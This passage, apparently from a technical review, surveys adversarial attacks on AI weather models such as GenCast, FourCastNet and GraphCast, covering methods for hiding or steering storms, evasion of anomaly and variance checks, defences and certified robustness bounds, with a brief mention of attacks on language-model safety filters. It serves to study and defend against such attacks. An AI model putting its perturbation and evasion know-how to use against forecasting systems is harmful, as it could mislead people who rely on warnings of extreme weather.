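Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. GenCast correctly predicted its strengthening and heavy rain when it started from the original data. With the perturbed data, the rain disappeared from the forecast for the target region. In the intermediate forecast steps, the storm drops its rain over the ocean and weakens before reaching land, which the paper describes as plausible.

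For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack minimised the forecast temperature in the eastern part of the affected area. This also removed the heat from neighbouring areas and left the regions around the North Sea at 5 to 10°C, which any forecaster would question during a heat wave. According to the paper, an attacker could avoid this overshoot by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

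A forecast of Hurricane Katrina (2005) tested the attack's precision. The attack reduced the wind at the original landfall near New Orleans and increased it at another point on the coast, and the predicted track moved to the new location. The track was traced by the lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so the network had moved the storm's pressure centre along with its wind.

These three cases are demonstrations and can't give a success rate. GenCast's training data covered 1979 to 2018, including the weather of 2005 and 2006. The original forecasts of Katrina and the heat wave may therefore be unusually good, but the forecasts for Amphan and the 100 cities don't have this problem.

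A real attacker would also have to sustain the manipulation until people had acted on it, as the paper acknowledges. Forecasters receive a new forecast every few hours, and one based on unaltered observations would show the storm again. The paper adds that persistence might even help, because each analysis carries traces of earlier observations and the attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period.

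Other researchers are less convinced that the altered weather looks natural. When Ueyama and colleagues applied the attack to their 219 rain events, it removed nearly all the rain from the target regions. In India and Mozambique the rain disappeared without any increase nearby, which they consider unrealistic. Their own method, which steers GenCast's denoising process instead of perturbing the state directly, removed less rain and pushed some of it into neighbouring areas. They were promoting a rival method, though, and they had changed the attack to perturb only wind and temperature and look 12 hours ahead. Still, Froelich and Engelke (2026) found a similar problem with GraphCast in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*. Standard attacks steered tropical cyclones effectively but did not reproduce realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential, a measure of the height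 of pressure surfaces. Given the results of both studies, the plausible decline of Amphan may not be typical.

### Whether anyone would notice

Weather centres already check incoming data for values that are inconsistent with their neighbours or far from the expected range. Imgrund and colleagues argue that these checks catch ordinary errors and not perturbations designed to stay within the noise. They therefore tried a statistical test under conditions that favour the defender. They modelled the perturbed state as the true state plus two kinds of random noise:

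X̄ = X + N(0, σ_b²) + N(0, ε²)

Here N(0, σ_b²) is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ_b². The analysis assumes that the defender knows σ_b exactly and that it never changes. The defender uses a chi-square test to check whether the variance of the total noise exceeds σ_b². The table gives the estimated probability of detecting perturbations just large enough to produce an extreme forecast.

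| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The DP-Attacker result for temperature is another reason to prefer the larger reading of the budget. That attack reached the temperature threshold with less than the full 0.25%. On the literal reading, its perturbation would have increased the variance by less than 0.001%, which is too small a change for a test on five million values to detect at a rate of nearly 50%.

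The low detection rates for the new attack apply only to its smallest successful perturbations. The authors used the full budget to produce the hurricane-strength winds and to hide the three real events. At that budget, the variance rises by about 0.5%, roughly three times the rise at 0.08%, and the test would detect the attack more often.

The detection rates also depend heavily on how much data the test uses. With M independent values, the uncertainty in the measured variance is about √(2/M) of the variance. For five million values this is 0.06%, while a noise increase of 0.08% raises the variance by 0.16%. A defender who pooled the whole state and knew σ_b exactly would have a fair chance of noticing the increase. Detection rates near 3% therefore imply a smaller sample or a very strict threshold for raising an alarm, but the paper specifies neither the sample size nor the threshold. Errors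 at neighbouring points resemble one another, so five million values carry far less independent information than the formula assumes. The paper also stresses that the natural variance changes with the weather, and nobody knows that variance to a fraction of a percent.

A more serious weakness is that the model treats the perturbation as random noise. The attacker computes it from a gradient, so it has a pattern, which a variance test doesn't measure. For instance, wind and pressure normally vary together, and a computed perturbation may break that relationship. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack's perturbations had unrealistic profiles across heights and variables. The experiment shows that a defender who measures only the amount of noise will probably miss the smallest successful perturbations, but it doesn't justify the paper's broader description of them as "statistically indistinguishable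 from natural noise".

### What the authors recommend

In the final version, Imgrund and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They added a passage saying that physical inconsistencies might reveal a perturbation, because their attack does not enforce physical relationships. They warn that genuine observations contain inconsistencies too, and that an anomaly detector may raise false alarms in extreme weather, which is anomalous by definition. An attacker could also adapt by using a method like that of Ueyama and colleagues, which produces more natural-looking changes but has less effect on the forecast. A consistency check would still be useful, because it would probably force the attacker to accept a weaker result.

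Another option is to check the AI forecast against a physics-based one whenever the AI predicts extreme weather. The paper rejects this as insufficient because a hidden storm would never trigger the check. That objection holds only if forecasters run the physics-based model selectively. ECMWF and NOAA run theirs every day, and NOAA's HGEFS combines both kinds of forecast. A storm missing from only one of them would show up as a disagreement, unless the perturbation also misled the physics-based model. The paper's stronger objection is that AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately, so forecasters would not know which model to believe when the two disagreed. Mahendran and colleagues suggest combining several models, since there may be no perturbation that misleads all of them and is still small enough to pass as noise.

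Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them, has worked in other fields. Imgrund and colleagues expect it to be too expensive for weather models or to make their forecasts worse. Mahendran and colleagues add that a model trained to ignore small differences in the atmosphere would lose skill, because some of them matter. They recommend adversarial training only where a model reacts strongly to a change that should not matter. As a more practical measure, Imgrund and colleagues want developers to test new models against attacks like theirs. Testing would not remove the threat, but it could lead to models whose forecasts an attacker can change only with larger, more visible perturbations.

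They also propose using only trusted data sources for military, space and other safety-critical forecasts. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, and an attacker might still compromise a trusted source. For other uses, they argue that large-scale deployment of AI weather models should wait "unless the underlying data sources can be fully trusted".

Weather agencies did not delay deployment. AIFS was already in operation when the preprint appeared, and NOAA launched its AI models two months after the conference. The paper's call for delay also goes further than its experiment supports, because the experiment perturbed the finished analysis and did not test whether one satellite's data could produce the same changes through data assimilation. The paper's case for routine robustness tests is much stronger, since anyone with the public weights can run them.

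The researchers say they have begun a responsible disclosure process with the GenCast team and hope to work with it on countermeasures. The team does not appear to have replied publicly.

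## White-box attacks on FourCastNet, GraphCast and regional models

In the GenCast attack, Imgrund and colleagues limited how much noise the perturbation could add, but not where it could go or how natural it had to look. Some other white-box attacks confine the perturbation to one variable or region, and others require it to be smooth or to preserve the statistical patterns of real weather. These limits are meant to make an attack harder to notice, but they also restrict how much the attacker can change the forecast.

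### WAAPO: making tomorrow's forecast resemble day five

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called WAAPO (Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization) to attack the first generation of FourCastNet, which predicts 20 variables. They looked for a perturbation to an initial ERA5 state from 2018 that would make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours after the start.

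Write F_t(x + δ) for the forecast at step t, T for the step under attack and z for the 120-hour target. WAAPO minimises:

L(δ) = ‖F_T(x + δ) − z‖² + λ Σ max(0, M − m) + λ Σ max(0, V − v)

The sums run over all variables and over the steps before T, including the perturbed start. M is the largest absolute value in a field. V is its total variation, which measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring grid points. Each variable has its own limits, m and v, and a penalty applies only when a field exceeds its limit. The weight λ is 0.01.

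Both penalties apply to the weather fields and not to δ itself, so WAAPO has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. Arif and colleagues describe m as the largest value that a variable reaches during a five-day forecast. Under that rule, the attacker could make Norway as hot as the Sahara without incurring the size penalty. But the limits in their appendix are below 0.00001 for 19 of the 20 variables, which doesn't fit the description, so it is unclear how the size penalty worked in practice.

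Two masks restrict the perturbation further. After each gradient step, WAAPO sets δ to zero for every variable outside a chosen set and at every grid point outside a chosen region. Arif and colleagues ran the attack without these restrictions, then on only the temperature two metres above the ground, and finally on that temperature within a rectangle over South America.

The unrestricted attack brought the 24-hour temperature forecast closer to the day-five state than to the true weather at 24 hours. The attack on temperature alone gave similar results, though the researchers had to cap the gradients, which grew large enough to make the optimisation unstable. They show both results as maps and give no error figures. The target is less extreme than it sounds because both times fall at the same hour of the day, so the attacker only has to replace one day's weather with that of four days later.

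The regional attack was less successful. It changed temperatures over South America and left other regions unchanged, but the new temperatures did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the network dilutes a local perturbation by mixing in information from neighbouring areas. Without the roughness penalty, the perturbation was also visible as a patch on the map.

They measured the size of δ by dividing its Euclidean norm by that of random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalised units. The ratio was 0.565 for the attack on temperature alone and 0.105 for the regional attack. They conclude that perturbations smaller than random noise can do disproportionate damage.

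That comparison is misleading, because according to their formula the noise covers all 20 variables while the attack changes only one. Spread over temperature alone, the first ratio implies a typical change of:

0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations

The standard deviation of this variable in ERA5 is about 21°C, so the typical change would be 16°C. The South American rectangle contains about 6% of the grid points, and the same calculation gives about 12°C there. If the researchers generated noise for temperature alone, the figure for the global attack would fall to 3.6°C. Even that is far larger than the few hundredths of a degree that the GenCast attack needed, and it could be as large as the resulting change in the forecast. The attack would also leave the temperature of the air higher up unchanged, and a weather centre's checks might well detect the mismatch. WAAPO therefore shows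 that an attacker can steer FourCastNet by changing a single variable, but not that the change would go unnoticed.

### What random noise does to the same models

Arif and colleagues contrast their attack with a test by FourCastNet's developers, who added noise of 0.3 standard deviations to the starting state. The average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast made without noise. This is fairly weak evidence that the model is insensitive to noise, because large errors in individual forecasts can cancel out in the average.

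Individual forecasts from the second generation, FourCastNetv2, also tolerate some noise. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) ran 84-hour forecasts of the 2018 hurricane, 30 at each noise level. Noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation barely affected the track. The track began to drift at 20%, but even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. Noise with a non-zero mean produced nonsense within a few steps, but this test was harsh because even the smallest bias was 2% of a variable's mean, or about 20 hectopascals of air pressure everywhere on Earth.

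Models differ widely under stronger noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added noise of one standard deviation to the inputs of eight models. Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, removed much of the noise and returned to realistic weather. GraphCast and AIFS produced severely disturbed forecasts. The original FourCastNet, which had tolerated noise of 0.3 standard deviations, diverged rapidly.

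Even the best results on a noise test are poor evidence that a model can resist attack. Noise drawn separately for each grid point varies sharply between neighbouring points, and a network that smooths its input removes much of it. An attacker who follows the gradient can find smoother patterns that survive the smoothing.

### FABLE: hiding a local change in fine detail

The attack in Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, takes nearly the opposite approach to WAAPO's roughness penalty and puts most of the perturbation into rapid variations. The researchers wanted to change the forecast at one place while leaving the rest of the map alone, and they judged the attack by three criteria:

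- Closeness is the sum of the absolute changes to the input, ‖δ‖₁. A lower value means a less visible perturbation.
- Faithfulness is how well the resulting forecast matches the attacker's target. They measure the absolute error separately inside and outside the targeted area, because an attack that produces the right false heat wave may also distort the weather elsewhere.
- Realism, which they call "geospatio-temporal realisticness", is how well the altered input preserves the similarity between neighbouring places and between successive times.

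FABLE first separates slow variations from fast ones with a Haar wavelet transform. For two neighbouring values a and b, the transform computes:

slow = (a + b) / √2

fast = (a − b) / √2

The slow coefficient represents the average of the two values, and the fast coefficient represents their difference. Changing only the fast coefficient raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. FABLE applies the transform along time, latitude and longitude in turn, so each block of eight values becomes one coefficient for the block's average and seven for different kinds of variation within it.

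The attacker then adjusts the coefficients C instead of the input values. With x′ for the input rebuilt from the altered coefficients C′, g for the forecast model and z for the target, the problem is:

minimise ‖g(x′) − z‖₂ / √K + λ Σ ω_f ‖C_f − C′_f‖₂, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

K is the number of forecast values, and f runs over the kinds of coefficient. The weight ω_f is 0.8 for coefficients that represent rapid variation in one dimension, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for all three, so the most rapid variations are penalized least. The block averages carry no penalty. The paper attributes some of FABLE's speed to leaving these averages unperturbed, but its pseudocode updates them too. The hard limit ε is very loose at 2.5 standard deviations, which for ERA5 temperature is more than 50°C.

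The experiments used two small models. One was CLCRN, a regional network Deng and colleagues trained on daily temperature and rainfall at 1,320 grid points across North America. The other was a version of FourCastNet they retrained on ERA5 at a grid spacing of 5.625 degrees, about 600 kilometres at the equator. It predicted the next 12 states of a single variable from the previous 12, so its input had 24,576 values, compared with about 21 million in the published model. The results therefore apply to a network with FourCastNet's architecture, not to the checkpoint NVIDIA released.

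For temperature, the attacker tried to move the forecast by 9 to 10°C, at one of ten US cities for CLCRN and at a random location and its eight neighbours for FourCastNet. The researchers ran 4,800 attacks for each CLCRN variable and 3,000 for each FourCastNet variable. The table compares FABLE with ALA, an earlier attack on renewable energy forecasts and the strongest competitor overall. All values are in normalised units, and lower is better.

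| Model and variable | Attack | Error inside target | Error outside target | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCRN, temperature | FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.0140 |
| | ALA | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.0149 |
| CLCRN, rainfall | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.0454 |
| | ALA | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.1258 |
| FourCastNet, temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.0087 |
| | ALA | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.0207 |
| FourCastNet, solar radiation | FABLE | 3.87 | 34.1 | 0.0024 |
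| | ALA | 1.52 | 40.4 | 0.0050 |

FABLE always changed the input least, but ALA always came closer to the target. For FourCastNet's temperature forecasts, ALA also had smaller errors outside the target, contrary to the paper's claim that FABLE's were consistently smaller. The closeness values, which measure how much the input changed, appear to be averages per input value. If so, FABLE changed FourCastNet's input temperatures by only about 0.2°C on average, and ALA by about 0.4°C.

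The other attacks had more obvious weaknesses. Random noise isn't aimed at the target, and a single gradient step stops far short of it. Projected gradient descent reaches the target, but its sign step changes every value by the same amount, however little that value influences the forecast, so it also alters places that have little to do with the attack. On CLCRN's temperature forecasts, projected gradient descent had an error of 9.7 outside the target, more than seven times FABLE's. Another method perturbed only the most influential locations, which usually kept the input closer to the original but missed the target by more in FourCastNet. Loosening ε reduced these earlier methods' error inside the target, but it moved the input further from the original and increased the error outside the target.

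Deng and colleagues also varied λ, the penalty on changing the coefficients, to show how much success an attacker gives up for a less visible perturbation. In CLCRN's temperature forecasts, raising λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ made the perturbation about 22 times smaller, while the error inside the target rose by only 46%. A further tenfold increase made the perturbation only a third smaller, but the error more than tripled to 2.05. The attack then did little better than random noise, which had an error of 2.22 in the main comparison.

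Standard anomaly detectors varied widely in how well they caught the altered inputs to FourCastNet. A detector based on principal component analysis, which learns the main patterns in clean data, caught 7% of FABLE's inputs and 9% of ALA's. Isolation Forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 95% and 97%, but about a third of its alarms were false. FABLE was slightly harder to detect than ALA in every test. None of the detectors could check whether temperature agreed with wind or pressure, because each model had only one variable as input.

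### Steering cyclones in GraphCast

Froelich and Engelke used adversarial attacks on a full-size model, the operational version of GraphCast at 0.25 degrees. They searched for starting states that would produce synthetic forecasts of tropical cyclones, in order to study storms that could have happened. The abstract of their poster for the 2026 meeting of the European Geosciences Union doesn't give the number of storms, the size of the perturbations or the distances involved.

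The attacks steered the storms but left them with unrealistically weak contrasts in temperature, wind and geopotential. GraphCast already tends to blur these contrasts because its developers trained it to minimise squared error. If it predicts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, it is penalised both where the storm is missing and where it shouldn't be, so predicting a blurred storm is safer. The attacks made the blurring worse, even in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned with a different loss to preserve small-scale features. The training loss is therefore probably not the only cause, and Froelich and Engelke are now studying neural networks' general preference for slow variations.

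A blurred storm would be an ambiguous sign of an attack, because AI models often underestimate a cyclone's strength without one. Lizerbram and colleagues found that the forecasts underestimated Hurricane Florence at every noise level, including zero. A forecaster who already discounts the predicted strength might still trust the false track.

In a second GraphCast study, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, the group behind FABLE (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) altered forecast cyclone tracks by perturbing the model's two input states. They used the public one-degree version and extracted the tracks from its forecasts with a separate program, TempestExtremes. They tested ten major storms over nine and a half days and limited each change to three standard deviations. Their method, Cyc-Attack, produced 65% of the desired tracks, compared with 4% for ALA. They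 counted a track as a success if at least half its points lay within two degrees of the target.

The attack moved the predicted Hurricane Zeta (2020) to target tracks that lay on average 180 and 240 kilometres from the original, but it worked less well at greater distances. At 480 kilometres, the predicted storm followed the target track only at first. At 755 kilometres, the original storm vanished but none appeared on the target track, so making a storm disappear was easier than moving it far away. The researchers point out that the attacker controls only two input states, while GraphCast computes the following 38.

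The paper's perturbed inputs also contained a fairly obvious sign of tampering. At the 300-hectopascal pressure level, the highest geopotential corresponded to a height of about 10,640 metres, whereas the maximum across 285 genuine cyclone cases was about 9,870 metres. The paper describes this as slightly outside the normal range, but a value 770 metres above the genuine maximum should fail even a simple range check. The paper's own detector, based on principal component analysis, flagged only 10% of the attacks at its middle threshold. Adjusting it using examples of the attack raised this to 70%.

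### How much realism costs the attacker

Attackers could usually change a forecast when the limits on them were loose, but they lost precision as the limits tightened. WAAPO could reshape a global temperature forecast but missed its target when confined to South America. FABLE could make the perturbation much smaller with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss became too large. Attackers could steer a cyclone in GraphCast's forecasts, but Froelich and Engelke could not also give it a realistic structure.

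The result also depends on which kind of realism the researchers require. WAAPO favours smooth fields, which may pass a comparison between neighbouring measurements but can be far from the expected temperature. FABLE keeps the average change small but makes neighbouring values differ in ways that a smoothing network might remove. None of these studies combined a tight budget with smoothness and physical agreement between variables, so it is still unknown how much damage an attacker could do under all three limits.

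In every study, the attacker had the forecast model's weights. Arif and colleagues assumed full access to FourCastNet, and Froelich and Engelke used GraphCast's own gradients. FABLE leaves black-box attacks and transfer between models to future work. Cyc-Attack comes closest to a black-box attack. Its attacker could not see inside TempestExtremes and trained a surrogate model to imitate it, but still had GraphCast's complete checkpoint.

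## What a white-box attack proves about worst-case robustness

The white-box attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast each produced specific perturbations that did a certain amount of harm. A better attack on the same model might do more harm with a perturbation of the same size, or the same harm with a smaller one. The results therefore depend on both the attack and the model, and separating the two requires two definitions.

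### Worst-case damage and the robust radius

Let D(δ) be the damage that a perturbation δ does, for example the increase in the forecast wind speed over a chosen city. For a model with random elements, such as GenCast, D can be the median or average increase over many runs. The worst-case damage is the largest value that any perturbation within the budget can reach:

W(ε) = max D(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

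A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, so W never falls as ε grows. Now suppose the attacker needs damage of at least τ, say enough extra wind to count as extreme. The robust radius is the smallest budget that makes this possible:

r* = the smallest ε for which W(ε) ≥ τ

Both numbers are specific to one starting state, one goal and one way of measuring δ. For example, GenCast has separate robust radii for wind over Leipzig on a given day and rain over Suez the next day.

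Nobody can compute W or r* exactly for networks of this size, but an attack gives a bound on each. If it finds a perturbation of size r_found that does damage of at least τ, then W(r_found) ≥ τ and r* ≤ r_found. Anyone with the checkpoint can confirm the damage by running the forecast with and without the perturbation, and the bounds hold regardless of how the attacker found it.

An attacker with only query access or a surrogate model still applies some δ to the target's input, and if that δ is within the budget, a white-box attacker could have chosen it too. No such attacker can therefore do more damage than W(ε) or succeed with a budget below r*. This makes the true r* a lower bound on robustness against all of them, including attackers who use methods not yet invented.

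This holds only if every attacker keeps to the same budget. Someone who controls several satellites may be able to make larger changes than the single-satellite attacker in the GenCast study. WAAPO had no overall budget at all, so the usual robust radius would be of little use in assessing it.

White-box tests are often used as a stand-in for r*. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes measured white-box robustness as an upper bound on worst-case robustness and a conservative lower bound on robustness against less informed attackers. The upper bound always holds, but the lower bound assumes that the white-box attack is at least as good as anything a less informed attacker would find, which is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed. Both r_found and the budget at which a less informed attacker succeeds are at least r*, but either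 could be the smaller of the two.

### Why a failed attack guarantees nothing

The GenCast experiments illustrate the gap between r_found and r*. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues succeeded at about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. AdvDM reached none of the extreme-weather thresholds even with the full budget of 0.25%, so a developer who had tested the model only with AdvDM might have concluded that r* was above 0.25% for all three variables.

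Measured by perturbation size, the developer's estimate would have been too high by a factor of at least 1.8 for wind and temperature and 2.2 for rain. Both tests used the same model and gave the attacker the same knowledge.

The better attack may not have found the true minimum either, because it ran for a limited number of steps on a shortened version of the denoising process. Its thresholds are upper bounds on the average r* over the targets, and the true averages may be lower by an unknown amount.

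Some attacks fail because the gradient is misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. A simple cause is a clamp, a rule that forces a value into a permitted range. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest restricting relative humidity to between 0 and 100% as a safeguard. If a network's raw value is 104%, the clamp returns 100%, and a slight change in the raw value doesn't affect the result, so the gradient through the clamp is zero. But lowering the raw value by 10 points would bring the result down to 94%. The safeguard may be a good idea for other reasons, but it can make a model look more robust than it is.

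Masking can also let a transfer attack beat a white-box one. Take a single input value, a budget of 1 and a target model with this damage function:

D(δ) = δ − 0.02 sin(100δ)

Apart from a small ripple, the damage rises steadily with δ and reaches 1.01 at δ = 1. But the slope at δ = 0 is 1 − 2 = −1, so the gradient there points away from δ = 1. A white-box attacker who follows it in small steps stops at the top of a ripple near δ = −0.01, where the damage is only 0.007. Suppose another attacker has a surrogate without the ripple, D(δ) = δ. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so this attacker reaches δ = 1. On the target, that perturbation does nearly 150 times as much damage as the white-box attacker's.

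This is consistent with the ordering of attackers, because the white-box attacker could also have used δ = 1 but searched badly and missed it. A developer should run transfer and query attacks alongside the white-box one and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If a transfer attack finds the smallest one, the white-box attack probably needs fixing.

Randomness can also make a model look more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues tested language-model defences that randomly alter a prompt before a safety filter checks it. Their white-box attack could add enough text to change the prompt's apparent meaning, so they expected the filters to have little real robustness. Yet the filters still appeared more than 60% robust under the attack. They conclude that the randomness obstructed the attack's search and that attacks alone can't evaluate such systems. The same caution applies to weather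 models that draw random numbers, such as GenCast and Google DeepMind's cyclone model.

### A linear example in five million dimensions

A linear model of the damage is simple enough to solve and shows clearly how much an attacker loses by knowing less. Suppose the damage is D(δ) = g · δ, where g is the gradient of the damage, and the budget limits the Euclidean norm |δ|. Let the input have n = 5 million values, roughly the size of one GenCast state on the one-degree grid.

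The dot product equals |g||δ| times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A white-box attacker points δ straight along g and gets the maximum:

W(ε) = ε|g|, and so r* = τ/|g|

A transfer attacker has only a surrogate's gradient, which lies at some angle θ to the target model's gradient g. A perturbation δ of size ε along the surrogate's gradient does damage of ε|g| cos θ. Reaching the damage threshold τ therefore takes a budget of r*/cos θ, where r* = τ/|g| is the budget a white-box attacker needs.

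An attacker who knows nothing about the model can choose a direction at random. The squared cosines between g and any n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared cosine for a random direction is 1/n. The typical effect therefore has size ε|g|/√n, about 0.0004 of the maximum, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

| Direction of the perturbation | Damage as a share of W(ε) | Budget needed |
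|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradient | 1 | r* |
| A surrogate's gradient at 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 r* |
| A surrogate's gradient at 60° | 0.50 | 2 r* |
| A surrogate's gradient at 85° | 0.087 | 11 r* |
| A surrogate's gradient at 89° | 0.017 | 57 r* |
| Random | typically 0.0004 | about 2,200 r* |

A surrogate can help an attacker a lot even when its gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's. In five million dimensions, a random direction typically lies within 0.03° of a right angle to the target's gradient, so a perturbation along a surrogate gradient at 89° does about 39 times as much damage as a random one. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gradients of real weather models are at 30° or at 89° to each other, and how many queries an attacker would need to reduce the angle.

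The example also quantifies how little a noise test reveals about r*. Independent noise with a standard deviation of s in every value has a norm of about s√n and a typical effect of s|g|. A perturbation along the gradient has the same effect with a norm of only s, or a typical change of s/√n per value. FourCastNetv2's track for Hurricane Florence began to drift when the noise reached 20% of each variable's standard deviation. In the linear model, a perturbation along the gradient could cause the same drift with typical changes of 0.009% of that standard deviation.

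Real models are linear only for small perturbations. If the gradient of D changes by at most β|δ| between the starting state and a state at distance |δ|, the linear answer is off by at most βε²/2:

ε|g| − βε²/2 ≤ W(ε) ≤ ε|g| + βε²/2

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case damage, which no attack can provide. But the bound is valid only if β holds for every state within the budget. Testing a few thousand states can't establish that, just as a failed attack can't establish robustness, because either search could miss the worst case.

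### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can do more than a given amount of damage. The most direct kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the damage never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Then W(ε) ≤ Kε and r* ≥ τ/K. Together with an attack, this encloses the robust radius from both sides:

τ/K ≤ r* ≤ r_found

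In the linear example K = |g|, so the two sides are equal. For a deep network they are usually far apart. The easiest valid K to compute is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this product doesn't reflect how the network behaves near a particular input. The product is even less useful for a forecast, because the model feeds its output back in. If each of the 160 denoising passes in a two-day GenCast forecast had a constant of only 1.1, the product would be about 4 million. That bound would be valid, but it would allow almost any forecast after almost any perturbation.

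Randomised smoothing gets around the layers by adding noise. Instead of one forecast, the forecaster makes many, each from an input with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and uses the average or the majority result. Let p(x) be the share of these forecasts that show a storm over a certain city, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiably robust networks, explains that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the underlying model is. For any perturbation δ, this gives:

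Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + |δ|/σ

To make at least half of the forecasts show a storm, an attacker must raise the left-hand side to at least zero. This requires a perturbation with norm at least −σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), so this value is a certified lower bound on r* for the smoothed system.

The forecaster has to estimate p(x) from a limited number of runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes certificates that do this with confidence limits. If none of 51 noisy forecasts (the size of ECMWF's ensemble) contains a storm, the true share of noisy forecasts with a storm is below 5.7% with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 1.58σ.

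A certified Euclidean radius allows only a small change per value when the change is spread over a large input. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that a guarantee against changes of ε in every one of d values needs a Euclidean radius of ε√d. It also reports that smoothing was competitive on small colour images, which have about 3,000 values, when the perturbation budget was small, but could not give useful guarantees at larger budgets. A GenCast state has five million values, so the required radius would be about 2,236ε.

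If the noise level σ equals the background error, a certified radius of 1.58σ covers typical changes to each input value of 0.07% of that error. The GenCast attack's full budget allows about 7%, a hundred times as much. To certify that budget with the same number of forecasts, the forecaster would have to add noise a hundred times larger than the background error, which would erase the weather in the input.

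Forecasts of temperature or wind speed raise another difficulty, because they are continuous quantities with no majority to count. *FS-IQA* (2025), a study of models that score image quality, calls certification fundamentally harder for such outputs than for categories. One option is to average the noisy forecasts:

f̄(x) = E[f(x + η)], where η is normal noise with variance σ² in every value

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses this definition for models that predict how road users will move. A guarantee for the average needs limits on the output. If wind speed always lies between 0 and 60 metres per second, a perturbation with a norm of σ can shift the average by at most 60/√(2π), or about 24 metres per second, which is a weak guarantee.

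Taking the median usually works better. Under any perturbation with a norm of up to ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the unattacked forecasts, which are the 16th and 84th percentiles when ε = σ. If the noisy forecasts are close together, the guarantee is tight regardless of the variable's physical limits.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a certified bound for a global weather model. The closest work on forecasting is *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), which proves smoothing guarantees for models that predict ordinary time series. Research on certifying models with continuous outputs is still at an early stage. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) obtains significantly tighter certificates by using the gradient of the smoothed model as well as its average, but demonstrates them on a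 network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. GraphCast's input is about 600,000 times larger than the 784-pixel images that network takes.

A smoothing certificate would also apply only to the smoothed forecast. A centre that kept publishing the ordinary one would gain nothing from it.

### Singular vectors and the chaos objection

A large r* may not be desirable for weather, although this section has treated it as desirable so far. Mahendran and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the radius around a state within which the model's detection of an extreme event doesn't change, and add that the natural variability of weather constrains this radius. If the real atmosphere is balanced between a storm and no storm, even a perfect model will have a small robust radius. A model that gave the same forecast for every state near that balance would be more robust, but its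 forecast would be wrong for some of those states.

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) formalizes the parallel between chaos and adversarial perturbations. It treats the layers of a network as the time steps of a dynamical system, in which a small difference typically grows like e^(λL) over L layers. When that factor is very large, the initial difference counts as an adversarial perturbation. A weather model can amplify a difference because the real weather would amplify it too, or because of some quirk in the network.

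Meteorologists have been calculating worst-case perturbations since the 1990s, without any attacker in mind. They call them singular vectors. Diaconescu and Laprise (2012) define these as the perpendicular set of perturbations that, according to linear theory, grow fastest over a fixed time under a chosen measure of size. Let M be the Jacobian of the whole forecast over that time, so that a small δ at the start becomes Mδ at the end. The growth factor is |Mδ|/|δ|, and the perturbations that maximise it solve:

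MᵀM v = s² v

The leading singular vector is the solution with the largest s, written s₁. If the damage is the total change in the forecast, then W(ε) = s₁ε to a first approximation. If the damage is a single number, such as the wind over one city, M has only one row and the leading singular vector is the gradient direction g/|g|. The linear example is therefore a singular vector calculation for a single output.

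ECMWF uses singular vectors to choose the starting states for its physics-based ensemble, so that the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty. Leutbecher's *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* describes a calculation over 48 hours, which is short enough for the linear approximation to work. As of 2026, ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* still has a chapter on the method. Forecasters can also look for the perturbations that matter most to one region. Leutbecher's *Ensemble Prediction* explains that they do this by replacing M with PM, where P sets everything outside the region to zero. An attacker who targets the weather over London restricts the calculation in much the same way.

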